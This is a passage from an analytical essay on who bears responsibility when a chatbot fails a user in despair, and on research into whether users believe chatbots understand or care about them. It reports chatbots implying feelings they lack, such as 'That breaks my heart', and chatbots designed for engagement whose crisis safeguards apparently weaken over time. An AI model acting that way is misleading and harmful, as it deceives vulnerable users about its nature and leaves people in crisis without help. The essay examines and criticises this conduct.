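| A therapist | Asks about suicidal thoughts, judges the risk and agrees a plan with him | Sees him again or refers him to someone else | A professional board or a court |
| A crisis line | Provides a trained listener, and seeks emergency help if he is in immediate danger | Usually owes him little beyond telling him where else to go | The charity or public body that runs it |
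| A manufacturer of ordinary goods | Owes him nothing personal, only a reasonably safe product with proper warnings | Fixes or recalls a product that proves dangerous | Regulators and courts |

The therapist's duties are the strictest. As Novakovic explains in *Does your therapy bot really care about you?* (2025), psychologists have specialist knowledge and authority over vulnerable patients, so the law requires them to act in the patient's best interests. In Australia, where she works, the Psychology Board can discipline psychologists who don't. A friend's duties come from the friendship and require no skill, so few people would blame a friend for missing a sign that a therapist should notice.

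The company behind the assistant doesn't clearly belong in any of these rows. It sells a product, but the product talks like a friend and some people use it as a therapist.

### What makes someone responsible

The word "responsible" has several meanings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates them with a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got into her eye, she caused the deaths but is not to blame. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is morally responsible, meaning it would be fair to blame or punish her. Her job also gives her a role responsibility, the duty to keep the laboratory safe.

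Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012): the person had some control over what happened, could have known what her action might lead to, and was free to act differently. Ignorance is no excuse if she had a duty to know, so a driver who never learned that red means stop is still to blame if she runs a light and causes a crash. Answerability also requires a person to face those her action affected. She may have to explain herself, apologize or put things right, and their anger may make her act differently next time.

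The chatbot's reply helped cause whatever the manager did next, but a faulty brake can also cause things without being morally responsible for them. Most philosophers deny that present computers can be morally responsible. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, compares algorithms to imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. She argues that something that has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to inflict it, and that something that cares about nothing cannot act for moral reasons. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, it does so because it is following an instruction, not because the person's arms ache.

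Véliz also wrote that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. That claim is harder to defend now, since a user who points out a flaw in a chatbot's advice will often get different advice. Her argument from feeling still holds, though it is only as certain as the claim that chatbots feel nothing.

A more practical argument, which doesn't depend on consciousness, is that blame works on people because they have something to lose, such as their job or their friends' respect. A chatbot has nothing comparable to lose, so even if the manager complained to it the next day, someone else who typed the same message could still get the same reply.

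The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders proposed treating artificial agents as accountable but not responsible, much as people correct a dog that damages property without thinking it guilty. People could modify or delete a program that behaves badly, but someone at the company would have to decide to do that. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects that treating the program as a moral agent draws attention away from the people who built and deployed it.

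### The responsibility gap

If the chatbot can't be responsible, its makers and users are the obvious candidates. But Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that it may be unfair to blame any of them for what a learning machine does.

In his account, responsibility for machines normally follows control. The maker specifies what the machine does, in a manual or by common understanding, so the operator can predict its behaviour. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

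Learning machines upset this arrangement. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and explain every error, but someone who trains a neural network cannot read what it has learned and can only test how it behaves. If the machine goes on learning after the sale, it also changes in response to people and places its maker has never seen. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and then runs into a child. The child's parents didn't teach it to gallop, and the maker may have had no way to foresee that it would. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

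The manager's case fits this description in some ways. Nobody at the company wrote the reply or decided that this man should not get a phone number, and no manual specifies what a general assistant does when someone despairs. But the underlying model doesn't ordinarily learn from its conversations. Before releasing it, the company can send it thousands of messages like his, count how many replies suggest contacting someone, and retrain it if too few do.

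Matthias thought that statistics of this kind could not settle who is responsible for a particular error. However, a company with many users chooses what rate of error to accept. If 5% of replies to messages like the manager's fail to mention anyone he could contact, the company can expect about 50,000 such replies for every million of those messages. Matthias also conceded that a maker might be to blame for selling a learning machine without proper warning of its dangers.

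Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap argue that people who deploy such a machine are responsible because they knew it was unpredictable and used it anyway. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares them to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew the risk when she got in. This argument covers only harms that someone could or should have foreseen, and the chapter accepts that a gap may remain for other harms.

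Chatbot companies can foresee despair among their users. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites OpenAI's own data, in which more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress. A company could more plausibly have claimed to be surprised by the first reports of users who became delusional during long conversations, but it can't claim that now.

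Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think the debate has focused on the wrong conditions for responsibility. People often don't know why they acted as they did, and others still expect them to answer for it. A doctor who misses a diagnosis may be unable to say why, yet she and her patient both know that she must answer for it. An automated system might give the patient the same wrong diagnosis, with a medical professional only checking samples of its results alongside a team of engineers and data scientists. None of them would have met the patient, and it is unclear which of them should answer to him. If a single medic had built and run the whole system, she would clearly be answerable, although she might understand its error no better than the team did.

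Vallor and Vierkant describe a "vulnerability gap", in which the patient is exposed to the system's mistakes but nobody behind the system is vulnerable to him. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the Gap* that, unless we accept that a group can itself be responsible, the responsibility gap comes down to the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. This seems the better diagnosis for the manager, because many people made choices that affected the reply but he couldn't ring any of them.

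### The maker

On the maker view, the company that develops the chatbot should answer for it. The company chose the warm tone, the way the product responds to despair, and the training that favours replies people like. It earns more when people come back. It is also the only party that can examine large numbers of conversations and see how they usually go.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that the law should require chatbot companies to prevent reasonably foreseeable harms to minors and to publish the results of safety tests. It doubts that companies will do enough voluntarily, because they profit from engagement. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim of improving "re-engagement and user retention". It also reports that in October 2026 the nonprofit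 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. That published finding would make it hard for OpenAI to claim that it could not have foreseen the same failure in its adult product.

Some users of companion apps reason the same way. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) said the chatbot seemed to try to stop them "less and less", and found it hard to believe the developers didn't know. This is one user's inference and doesn't show what the developers knew. Still, a company that sells long conversations has a duty to find out whether its safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

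The maker view needs a definition of harm, because the manager did feel better. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) counts a person as harmed if he is worse off overall than he would have been either without the chatbot or with a more responsibly designed one. Without the chatbot, the manager might have lain awake until dawn, so he gained by that comparison. A better chatbot might have comforted him and also asked whether he was safe and whether his sister knew how he felt. If that would have left him better off, the actual product harmed him, even though it helped.

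Almost any product could be faulted under this definition, since it is nearly always possible to imagine a better one. A fairer standard is what a careful company could have built and tested at the time. Such a company could clearly have built and tested a chatbot that asks directly about suicide and suggests contacting someone.

The company may object that it doesn't write the conversations. The user decides what to say and, on some products, whom he is talking to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) points out that on Character.AI users write the characters, so they help write what follows. It cites research in which people divided the blame for unexpected replies among users, companies and developers, depending on the context, the severity of the content and who seemed to be in control. So if someone spends an hour coaxing a chatbot past its safeguards, the company's share of the blame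 should shrink. But the manager just typed a plain sentence that any company should expect to receive every night, and on the maker view, the company is to blame for what the reply left out.

A company that is to blame may no longer be around to be held responsible. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while Disney was bidding for a licence to its technology. People who mainly want to prevent harm therefore want companies to have duties before anything goes wrong, as well as liability afterwards.

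### The maker as a fiduciary

The law requires fiduciaries, such as lawyers, doctors and trustees, to act loyally towards the people who depend on them. They may not put their own profits first, whereas a manufacturer may as long as its product is reasonably safe. Suppose a company learns that users are slightly less likely to return when its chatbot asks, "Is there someone you could ring?" As a manufacturer, the company could weigh the lost revenue against the benefit to users, but as a fiduciary it would have to make the chatbot ask whenever that was in the user's interest.

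The law professor Jack Balkin has argued since 2014 that some online businesses should have duties of this kind. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), he called them "information fiduciaries", which he defines, as quoted in Haupt's *Platforms as Trustees* (2020), as people or businesses that have taken on special duties about the information they obtain through a relationship. Balkin and Zittrain compare digital companies with older fiduciaries. They argue that people can hardly do without these companies, that the companies collect information that could hurt the people who supply it, and that they can watch their customers far more easily than their customers can watch them.

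Balkin's proposal predates today's chatbots and deals mainly with data. Several writers have since extended the idea to what a chatbot tells its users. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that designers should build conversational agents to serve the user's best interests. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, proposes duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality for companies that offer AI systems to vulnerable people. The duty of loyalty would forbid these companies to exploit emotional reliance.

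The case for such duties is that users already give chatbots a kind of trust that the law protects elsewhere. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* observes that patients give a therapist emotional authority by turning to her for help, and expects many users to give chatbots the same authority, and with it the power to harm them. In a post quoted in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, the law professor Nita Farahany writes, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Another law professor, Clare Huntington, interviewed in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, thinks regulators should start from the fact that people experience companion chatbots as a relationship, because rules written only for products or services will miss this.

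The best-known critique of Balkin's idea is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They wrote about Facebook, and their objections apply to chatbots to different degrees.

Khan and Pozen pointed out that Facebook gives its users access to a network, but doesn't offer the expert judgement about individual problems that a doctor does. This objection is weak against a chatbot, which replies to the manager about his own life. They also noted that a patient has to tell a doctor private things to get treatment, whereas Facebook doesn't need most of the data it collects to provide its service. A chatbot is more like the doctor here, since it can't respond to troubles that the user hasn't described.

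Their objection about consent is stronger. Someone who hires a lawyer understands and approves the main terms of the relationship, but more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it classified their interests and traits. Few people who confide in a chatbot are likely to know what the company told the model to do or rewarded it for in training.

Khan and Pozen's central objection is that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that what is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its shareholders. Only advertisers paid Facebook, so it had little reason to put users first. A chatbot company with paying subscribers has more reason to do so, because they can cancel. But subscribers who depend on the chatbot for comfort are less likely to cancel, so the company may still profit from a dependence that is bad for them.

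Defenders of the fiduciary view can reply that private hospitals have shareholders too, and their doctors still owe loyalty to patients. Fiduciary law exists because interests conflict, and it determines whose interests come first. Khan and Pozen would answer that if a company's business depends on the conflict, lawmakers should change the business, and that calling the company a fiduciary could make lawmakers complacent about its power. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* takes an intermediate position, treating the fiduciary idea as a useful model for legislation but not as an enforceable legal relationship.

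It is also hard to define what the makers of general assistants owe their users. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* would require the companies behind AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, to be loyal "within the scope of the delegated task". The manager delegated a shift rota, and it isn't obvious when his assistant became a confidant or whether the company ever agreed to provide one. Marks would tie the duty of care to what the system was built to do and what it can do. That makes the duty clear for a companion app, whose maker advertises it as a friend. The maker of a general assistant could argue that it never built a companion, but that argument is weak when so many people are known to use general assistants for emotional support.

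Under the fiduciary view, the company is also to blame in the manager's case, but what it did wrong depends on why the reply mentioned nobody else. The company was careless if it hadn't tested for this, but it was disloyal, which is worse, if it knew and left the reply unchanged because users who feel fully understood tend to stay.

### Users and parents

On the user view, competent adults are responsible for how they use a chatbot, as they are for what they read or drink and whose advice they take. The manager knew he was typing to a program. He could have phoned a friend or a crisis line, and he chose a private conversation that he could end whenever he liked. If the company must treat him as a patient because he admitted to feeling hopeless, he loses some control over his own affairs.

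People who hold this view also worry that users who benefit from chatbots could lose that help. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* is mainly about users who drift into crisis but says many of the benefits are real. *Technological folie à deux*, also a warning, accepts that many people stand to benefit from low-level psychological support and help thinking through problems with others. A company that has to pay for every tragedy but earns little from each person it comforts may withdraw the help altogether.

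As an example with invented numbers, suppose a conversation like the manager's is worth $5 to the average user and earns the company 10 cents, but one in twenty million ends in a death for which the company must pay $10 million. The company's expected cost is 50 cents per conversation, so it loses 40 cents on average and has good reason to make the chatbot refuse to discuss despair. Users would then lose something worth $5 to avoid an expected loss of 50 cents.

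This argument works well against making companies pay for every bad outcome, but less well against a duty of care, under which a company that took reasonable steps owes nothing for harm that happened anyway. Mentioning a helpline costs almost nothing, so a company would rather do that than give up the conversations. Supporters of the user view can answer that companies won't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable. A cautious company might then have its chatbot answer every sad message with a phone number, so some people would stop confiding in it.

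*Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) reports that most chatbot developers insist they are committed to responsible AI, though developers and users share no definition that would let anyone hold them to it. According to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, OpenAI and others acknowledge that safeguards for vulnerable users are missing. Yet Farahany complains that chatbots work as health authorities "while claiming they are not one", and Novakovic notes that Character.AI and Google denied responsibility when a mother sued them over her son's suicide. A company that promises to be responsible but disclaims responsibility for its product's advice leaves the user to bear the risk.

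Critics of the user view say that it places the most responsibility on people when they are least able to cope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that autonomy comes in degrees and that addiction or mental illness can reduce it. A man who feels hopeless may be unable to believe that ringing anyone would help, which is why a friend would suggest it. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) applies the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to chatbots. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for its failures.

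*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls the user the most obvious culprit, but its examples are a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car. Both put other people at risk, while the manager risked only himself. Calling him responsible can therefore mean only that he has less reason to complain, and it doesn't excuse a company that could easily have given him a better reply.

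Supporters can respond that sadness does not make an adult incompetent, and that treating everyone who feels hopeless as incapable would be insulting and often wrong. They are right about most people most of the time. A company can respect that by giving the manager a number to call and letting him decide whether to use it.

When the user is a child, the view that users are responsible shifts that responsibility to parents, who can set limits but often don't know how their children use chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a survey in which 86% of those aged 9 to 17 used AI, and warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards without telling their parents. In RAND's survey, most of the young people who took mental health advice from chatbots had told no one. It is fair to hold parents responsible for what they knew or should have noticed, but that excludes much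 of what children tell chatbots in private.

### Deployers and health services

People who think responsibility is shared start by asking why the manager was typing to a rota program at one in the morning. He may have asked his doctor for help in March and still been on a waiting list. His employer may have supplied the assistant and encouraged staff to use it for stress.

Disasters involving machines often have many causes. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died. The investigators found software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and inadequate follow-up of accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to blame any one person. On the view that responsibility is shared, a bad outcome for the manager would also have several causes.

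Some of the proposed duties are specific. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people often don't tell their therapists that they also confide in a chatbot, and advises therapists to ask. *Technological folie à deux* calls for coordinated action by researchers, clinicians, developers and regulators, including adding questions about chatbots to clinical assessments. When a clinic uses AI to write to patients, Han and colleagues want an identifiable clinician to review the riskier messages. They warn that this review is a formality unless the clinician has enough time, competence and authority.

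Sharing responsibility can also mean that nobody answers for the outcome. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline passenger whose flight an automated system has cancelled. The agent at the desk is nominally responsible for helping him, but she can only point him to an app, and they both know it would be unfair to shout at her. If the company, the employer, the clinic and the government each have a small part in what happens to the manager, he may likewise find that all four are nominally responsible but none can help him.

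The usual reply is to give each party a definite job. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* takes up the philosopher John Danaher's idea of "responsibilization", in which people accept responsibility that would otherwise belong to no one. The paper's version, in which responsibility is shared, could suit a clinic, where named staff can agree in advance who will answer to a patient. It suits the manager's late-night conversation less well, because only the company was in a position to accept responsibility.

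Blaming one party also doesn't have to reduce the blame on another. If two drivers race through a town and one of them hits a pedestrian, each can be fully to blame for racing. The health service can be at fault for the waiting list while the company is just as much at fault for the reply. But their faults differ. The waiting list affects everyone on it and comes from budgets that voters and ministers helped set, while the company could have changed the reply on its own within weeks.

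On the view that responsibility is shared, the company is responsible for failing to direct the manager to anyone, and the health service is responsible for how little help was available. His employer is responsible only if it offered the assistant as support for its staff, and his doctor only if she knew he was struggling and didn't follow up.

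## Whether and why users believe a chatbot understands them

When the warehouse manager read that he had been coping alone for a long time, he may have believed that something understood him, or he may just have liked reading it. The difference matters in both disputes because a company deceives its users only if they come to believe something false, and it bears more of the blame if its product led them to believe it. The most detailed evidence, from a small set of interviews, suggests that people can feel understood by a chatbot, doubt that it cares about them, and confide in it anyway.

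### Social habits and the wish for company

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues showed that people treat ordinary desktop computers much as they treat one another. People did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier. They rated a tutoring program as more informative about love and relationships when it had a female voice, and as better on technical subjects when it had a male voice. Yet the same people agreed that computers are not human and that nobody should treat them as if they were.

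Nass and Youngme Moon explained this in 2000 as a habit. When a machine answers in words and reacts to what people do, they follow routines they learned with other people, without checking whether those routines fit. Someone can thank a chatbot automatically, without believing anything about it.

A 2010 experiment by E.J. Lee suggests that people are less prone to respond to computers as if they were human when they are paying attention. Participants liked a computer that flattered them more than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of it and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had a second task to do at the same time. Someone typing to a chatbot while tired and upset is probably more like the distracted participants.

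About thirty years after the first experiments, researchers repeated some of them and found that people no longer reacted socially to desktop computers. If people stopped because they had grown used to computers, they may eventually stop reacting socially to chatbots too. But chatbots give far more social cues than desktop computers did in the 1990s, and they tailor each reply to the user.

Some people see more of a mind in a machine than others do. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors affect anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human characteristics to things that aren't human. The first is what people know. They know what it is like to be a person, so they reason about an unfamiliar thing from their own case unless they have a better way to understand it. The second is the wish to predict and control things. For example,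 a driver whose car starts only on some mornings may say that it is in a mood. The third is the wish for company, which gives lonely people more reason to find a companion in a machine.

All three factors apply to chatbots. A chatbot's text reads like a person's and few users know how the program produces it; nobody can predict exactly what it will write next; and it is available when nobody else is. Loneliness can't be the whole explanation, since most people who confide in a chatbot have someone else to talk to. The theory also implies that people who learn how a chatbot works should see less of a mind in it, which is what Weizenbaum hoped for when he explained how ELIZA worked.

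### The cues a chatbot supplies

For *That Breaks My Heart*, Oliver (2026) held twelve conversations with each of four general assistants in October 2025: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All four received the same messages about invented events, such as burning a tongue, losing a large sum of money, and a wild parakeet called Petey no longer visiting the family's balcony.

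Claude's reply about the burnt tongue began "Ugh, that's the worst!" and described how odd a burnt tongue feels for the rest of the day. On another occasion, Gemini answered a message about a minor mishap with "I know how that feels". A person who said these things would imply they had been through something similar. When Petey disappeared, Copilot wrote "That breaks my heart, chris", and ChatGPT wrote that one detail made its heart ache a little.

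Other replies showed that a chatbot can be sympathetic without claiming to feel anything. In reply to a message about a paper cut that had led to ruined paperwork, Copilot wrote that it could "feel the frustration radiating off that moment", while Claude wrote "That's incredibly frustrating", which describes the event. Claude did not always avoid implying a feeling, and began its reply about the lost money with "Oh god". Oliver wrote the messages to draw out empathy, so the conversations don't show how often chatbots write such things to ordinary users.

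How a product presents its replies also matters. For *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) gave ten prompts to each of six chatbots, including the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. They noted features that suggest a mind, such as a warm tone, memory, human names and biographies, and text that appears gradually, as if someone were typing. Language models do write one token at a time, so Bhat and Long overstate their case when they say that the full reply is typically ready almost at once and that the typing effect only imitates thought. The company could still wait and show the whole reply together.

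Bhat and Long acknowledge that their audit can't show whether any feature changes what users believe. Bhat's earlier experimental work is better evidence. It found that effects such as simulated typing changed how competent, empathic and trustworthy a program seemed, even though the program worked no better.

A chatbot's memory may matter more over time. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of how people use AI companions, reports that the same feature offers users more as they build up a shared history with the system. If a chatbot asks on the second day how a hospital appointment went, the user may just be impressed by the software. After six months of such questions, she may feel that it has been with her through an illness. But attachment doesn't always grow. Some participants used their companion less once they had regained their confidence or understood themselves better.

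### What makes a reply seem empathic

Many studies of artificial empathy ask outside raters to judge a conversation, but *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) asked the participants themselves. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with a chatbot on subjects they chose. About 30% of the conversations were about personal issues. Afterwards, the participants rated each reply on seven qualities: whether the chatbot recognized their feelings, grasped their point of view, responded appropriately, showed concern, showed interest, took their circumstances into account and remembered what they had told it.

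When participants ranked these qualities, grasping their point of view came first 54 times, responding appropriately 37 times and recognizing their feelings 36 times. Longer replies did not seem more empathic. One participant first thought of empathy as phrases like "wow that sounds really hard", but came to want a chatbot that would ask questions, comfort and advise at the right times. Another felt heard when the chatbot recalled that they had been cutting their dog's walks short.

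In one study, researchers assigned each participant to one of four chatbots. GPT-4 with added instructions to be empathic received overall ratings 0.35 to 0.47 points higher on a five-point scale than the other three, which included GPT-4 without those instructions. A company can therefore make the same model seem more empathic by changing instructions that users don't see.

Participants rated a conversation much lower overall, by about 0.66 points, when they rated any of its replies as poor, after allowing for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics. They rated the replies after the conversation ended, so general disappointment may have lowered both ratings. One participant wrote about the guilt and heartbreak of suing a sister. The chatbot replied that it was sorry but unable to help, and suggested a mental health professional or a trusted person. The participant accepted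 the suggestion but objected, "that's not how you lead." A company that wants its chatbot to direct people to human help has to consider how the reply begins.

Users also supplied some of the meaning themselves, as Weizenbaum said ELIZA's users did. The chatbot warned one participant that its examples were simplified and didn't cover every possible error. The participant took this as a sign that the chatbot was considering the request from several angles and not "just going through the motion".

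The seven ratings rose and fell together so closely that Suh and colleagues averaged them into one score. A user who thought the chatbot had understood the problem usually gave it a high rating for concern too. But users rated what the chatbot "demonstrates", so a high rating for concern doesn't mean the user thought it was actually concerned. The participants were also mostly comfortable with AI, and the models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) are now old.

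### Acting as if and believing

A woman who says her chatbot understands her may mean various things. One way to find out what she believes is to ask whether she would expect the chatbot to miss her if she stopped writing for a week. If she believes it cares, the question will make sense to her, and she may feel guilty about not writing. She will probably laugh at the question if she has only been acting as if the chatbot cares.

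In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) similarly distinguishes being ready to say that a chatbot is conscious from treating that claim as true when reasoning and making decisions. Peters adds that people's stated beliefs can differ from their automatic reactions. For example, a user may sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one.

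In a survey published in 2024 by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67% of 300 US residents attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT, as Andreea Zaman and Scott Hale report in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Peters cites this survey and one from 2025 as showing that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious. That is a stronger statement, because "some level" may include people who thought it only very slightly conscious. Surveys also record only what people say, and Peters points out that respondents may give the answer they think the researchers expect. The 2024 figure is now mainly of historical interest, because chatbots and people's experience of them have changed a great deal.

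The survey also suggested that people who used chatbots more attributed more consciousness to them. It questioned people only once, so it can't show whether using chatbots leads to the belief or the reverse. Zaman and Hale propose an experiment that could. Each participant would debate civic issues over five sessions with either an AI or a trained human, without knowing which. The researchers would vary whether the AI remembered earlier sessions and how readily it agreed, and look for a session at which participants' ratings of its mind suddenly rose. The experiment was still a plan when the volume appeared in March 2026.

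*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared talking to ChatGPT as a friend with keeping a journal, for only five days each. Of the 86 people recruited at a university in Singapore, 52 completed the study. Participants spent at least five minutes an evening, from Monday to Friday, on one activity, and did the other the following week. About half started with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and had a standard instruction to be friendly. Participants filled in a questionnaire at the end of each week.

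Participants rated the technology's empathy at 67.8 out of 100 after the week with the chatbot and 51.6 after the week of journaling. Their trust in AI hardly differed, at 3.30 and 3.25 out of 5. The empathy scale included statements such as "The system understood my intentions", so it measured perceived empathy, not whether people thought the chatbot had feelings. The result suggests that a few short, friendly conversations can make a chatbot seem more understanding without making people think AI is more reliable.

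Ho and colleagues describe increases, but they took no measurements before the experiment began, so they can only compare the two weeks. Participants rated AI as more alive after the chatbot week but not significantly more humanlike, and Ho and colleagues suggest that users may regard chatbots as separate living entities. Only the difference in liveliness was statistically significant, but the two differences were almost the same size (0.28 points for liveliness and 0.22 for human likeness), so the results don't support a contrast between them.

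Participants' self-esteem was slightly lower after the chatbot week than after journaling, at 2.63 against 2.72 on a four-point scale. This may well be chance, because the researchers compared 19 outcomes, and about one of those differences would normally be statistically significant even if the chatbot had no effect. The difference in perceived empathy is much too large to explain this way.

### Crediting understanding but not care

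*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what users think, based on interviews with 21 Americans. The researchers recruited people who had felt empathy from a chatbot at least once, and advertised the study as one about empathy to avoid attracting people especially worried about privacy. All 21 used ChatGPT, and all had used chatbots for therapy or companionship, among other things.

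The researchers first asked participants what empathy meant to them and sorted the answers into five components. Three are internal: understanding someone's experience, feeling something similar, and caring. These correspond closely to cognitive empathy, affective empathy and empathic concern. The other two are observable: expressing empathy in words or tone, and helping.

Almost all the participants (at least three-quarters) regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed simulation. Most thought a chatbot could not resonate with their feelings or care about them, and saw this as the main difference from human empathy. But they did think chatbots could understand them, express empathy and help. They felt understood when a chatbot went beyond repeating their words, remembered details, asked perceptive questions or recognized a feeling they hadn't mentioned. One participant said he felt "seen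 and understood" when a chatbot worked out the reasons for his feelings without being told.

This is close to what the evidence about chatbots supports. If these participants are typical, the deception argument applies to fewer users than critics suppose. But they may not be typical, and one of them described something between belief and disbelief, saying that people using AI "get to fake yourself into believing" that it has empathy because this is more comforting.

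People confided in chatbots even when they knew the chatbots didn't care. Almost all the participants said they shared more when they perceived empathy, and some had told chatbots about trauma or grief. One woman had talked to a chatbot at length after her father died. It recalled what she had told it before and said her feelings made sense. Another participant, one of those who most firmly denied that a chatbot could have empathy, said that an empathic chatbot makes people lower their guard because it seems more human. One would expect this combination from the older experiments on computers, since social habits don't depend on beliefs.

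Some participants were more willing to confide in a chatbot because it lacked real empathy. One man said he could tell ChatGPT more because he wouldn't feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. But the woman whose father had died said she would be less open about her trauma if the chatbot seemed fake or robotic. Participants also lost confidence in chatbots that offered sympathy instead of help. One participant felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then responded to his irritation without fixing the mistake.

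A few participants assumed that an empathic chatbot would protect their information better. One said he would share more with an app designed for emotional support because he would expect its makers to prioritize security. Others worried about privacy before the interviewers had raised it. Even so, most participants did nothing to protect themselves. Cao and colleagues write "most" in their results but "almost all" in their discussion, which they define as a larger share. One of the few precautions people described was typing instead of speaking, because it is easier to get carried away in a voice conversation.

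Participants wanted control over when a chatbot showed empathy, as well as over their data. They welcomed empathy when talking about personal matters but found it a nuisance when they wanted facts. One man had valued a chatbot's sympathy after his father's death, but not when the chatbot offered it again later, when he wanted a quick answer. A woman was happy for a chatbot to agree with her when she was venting, but wanted it to stay neutral about a disagreement with her husband. Participants also asked for automatic deletion, passwords on private conversations and independent checks that companies delete data as promised.

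The researchers recommend letting users set the level and kind of empathy, and having the chatbot display the current setting. They also suggest that it not ask for more details when someone only wants to be heard. They have not tested these ideas.

The study had 21 participants, all of whom had felt empathy from a chatbot, so it can't show how common any of these views are. The evidence that empathy leads to disclosure also rests on participants' own explanations. Disclosure could partly lead to empathy instead, because a person who writes about her father's death gives the chatbot much more to be sympathetic about than someone who asks for a recipe. An experiment could test whether empathy increases disclosure by randomly assigning people to a warm or a neutral chatbot and comparing what they disclose.

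### When believing that a chatbot is conscious is unreasonable

The beliefs of most of these interviewees were fairly modest. Peters asks about a bolder belief, that a chatbot is conscious, and whether people who express it deserve blame. Peters starts from the view that there is little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. But someone who says that one is conscious may have any of ten attitudes, and Peters judges them differently:

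| Attitude | What may lie behind the words | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | A company hints that its product has feelings, and is ready to deny it | Misleads others |
| Conformist affirmation | Someone gives the answer a survey seems to expect | Harmless |
| Allegiance affirmation | A member of an online fan group shows loyalty to it | Misleads others |
| Imaginative affirmation | A user plays along, as with a cartoon character | Harmless |
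| Acceptance | Someone treats the chatbot as conscious to be on the safe side | Harmless |
| In-between belief | A user sincerely says it is conscious, but her automatic reactions suggest otherwise | Borderline |
| Unbiased belief | A first-time user infers it from the conversation, and would change her mind if shown evidence | Harmless |
| Biased belief | A user wants it to be true and explains away the evidence | Irrational |
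| Non-bizarre delusion | A man is certain that his chatbot loves him, and his marriage breaks up over it | Irrational |
| Bizarre delusion | A user believes that the chatbot is a god with a mission for him | Irrational |

"Harmless" here refers only to the person's own thinking. An expert who treats chatbots as conscious as a precaution can still mislead the public if she doesn't explain that it is a precaution. Peters's example of strategic pretence is Replika, whose makers advertise an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that it is not a sentient being.

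An irrational belief is not always blameworthy. Peters uses the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of "epistemic innocence", which applies when an irrational belief significantly helps a person gain or keep knowledge and she has no access to a less irrational belief that would help her in the same way.

Peters thinks that people who know little about AI can meet both conditions. Suppose a man's first conversation with a chatbot convinces him that it is conscious, and he can't imagine how an unconscious machine could talk like that. If an expert tells him that it isn't conscious, the denial makes no sense to him, whereas his belief explains what he has seen and keeps him curious. Vulnerable people can meet the conditions too. A bereaved woman who is cut off from other people may keep telling her story because she believes that someone is listening, and this may help her hold on to her memories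 and sense of who she is. She might not be able to bear giving up the belief. Peters accepts that delusions also do serious damage, which may far outweigh such benefits, and recommends professional help for people with delusions.

Peters does blame two other groups for this belief, because they could adopt a better one and have no excuse for rejecting it. The first is people who understand roughly how chatbots work and could easily accept that theirs is just a machine, but prefer not to think about it because the conversations would be less fun. The second is developers and other technically trained people who ignore evidence they understand, sometimes because the belief is good for business.

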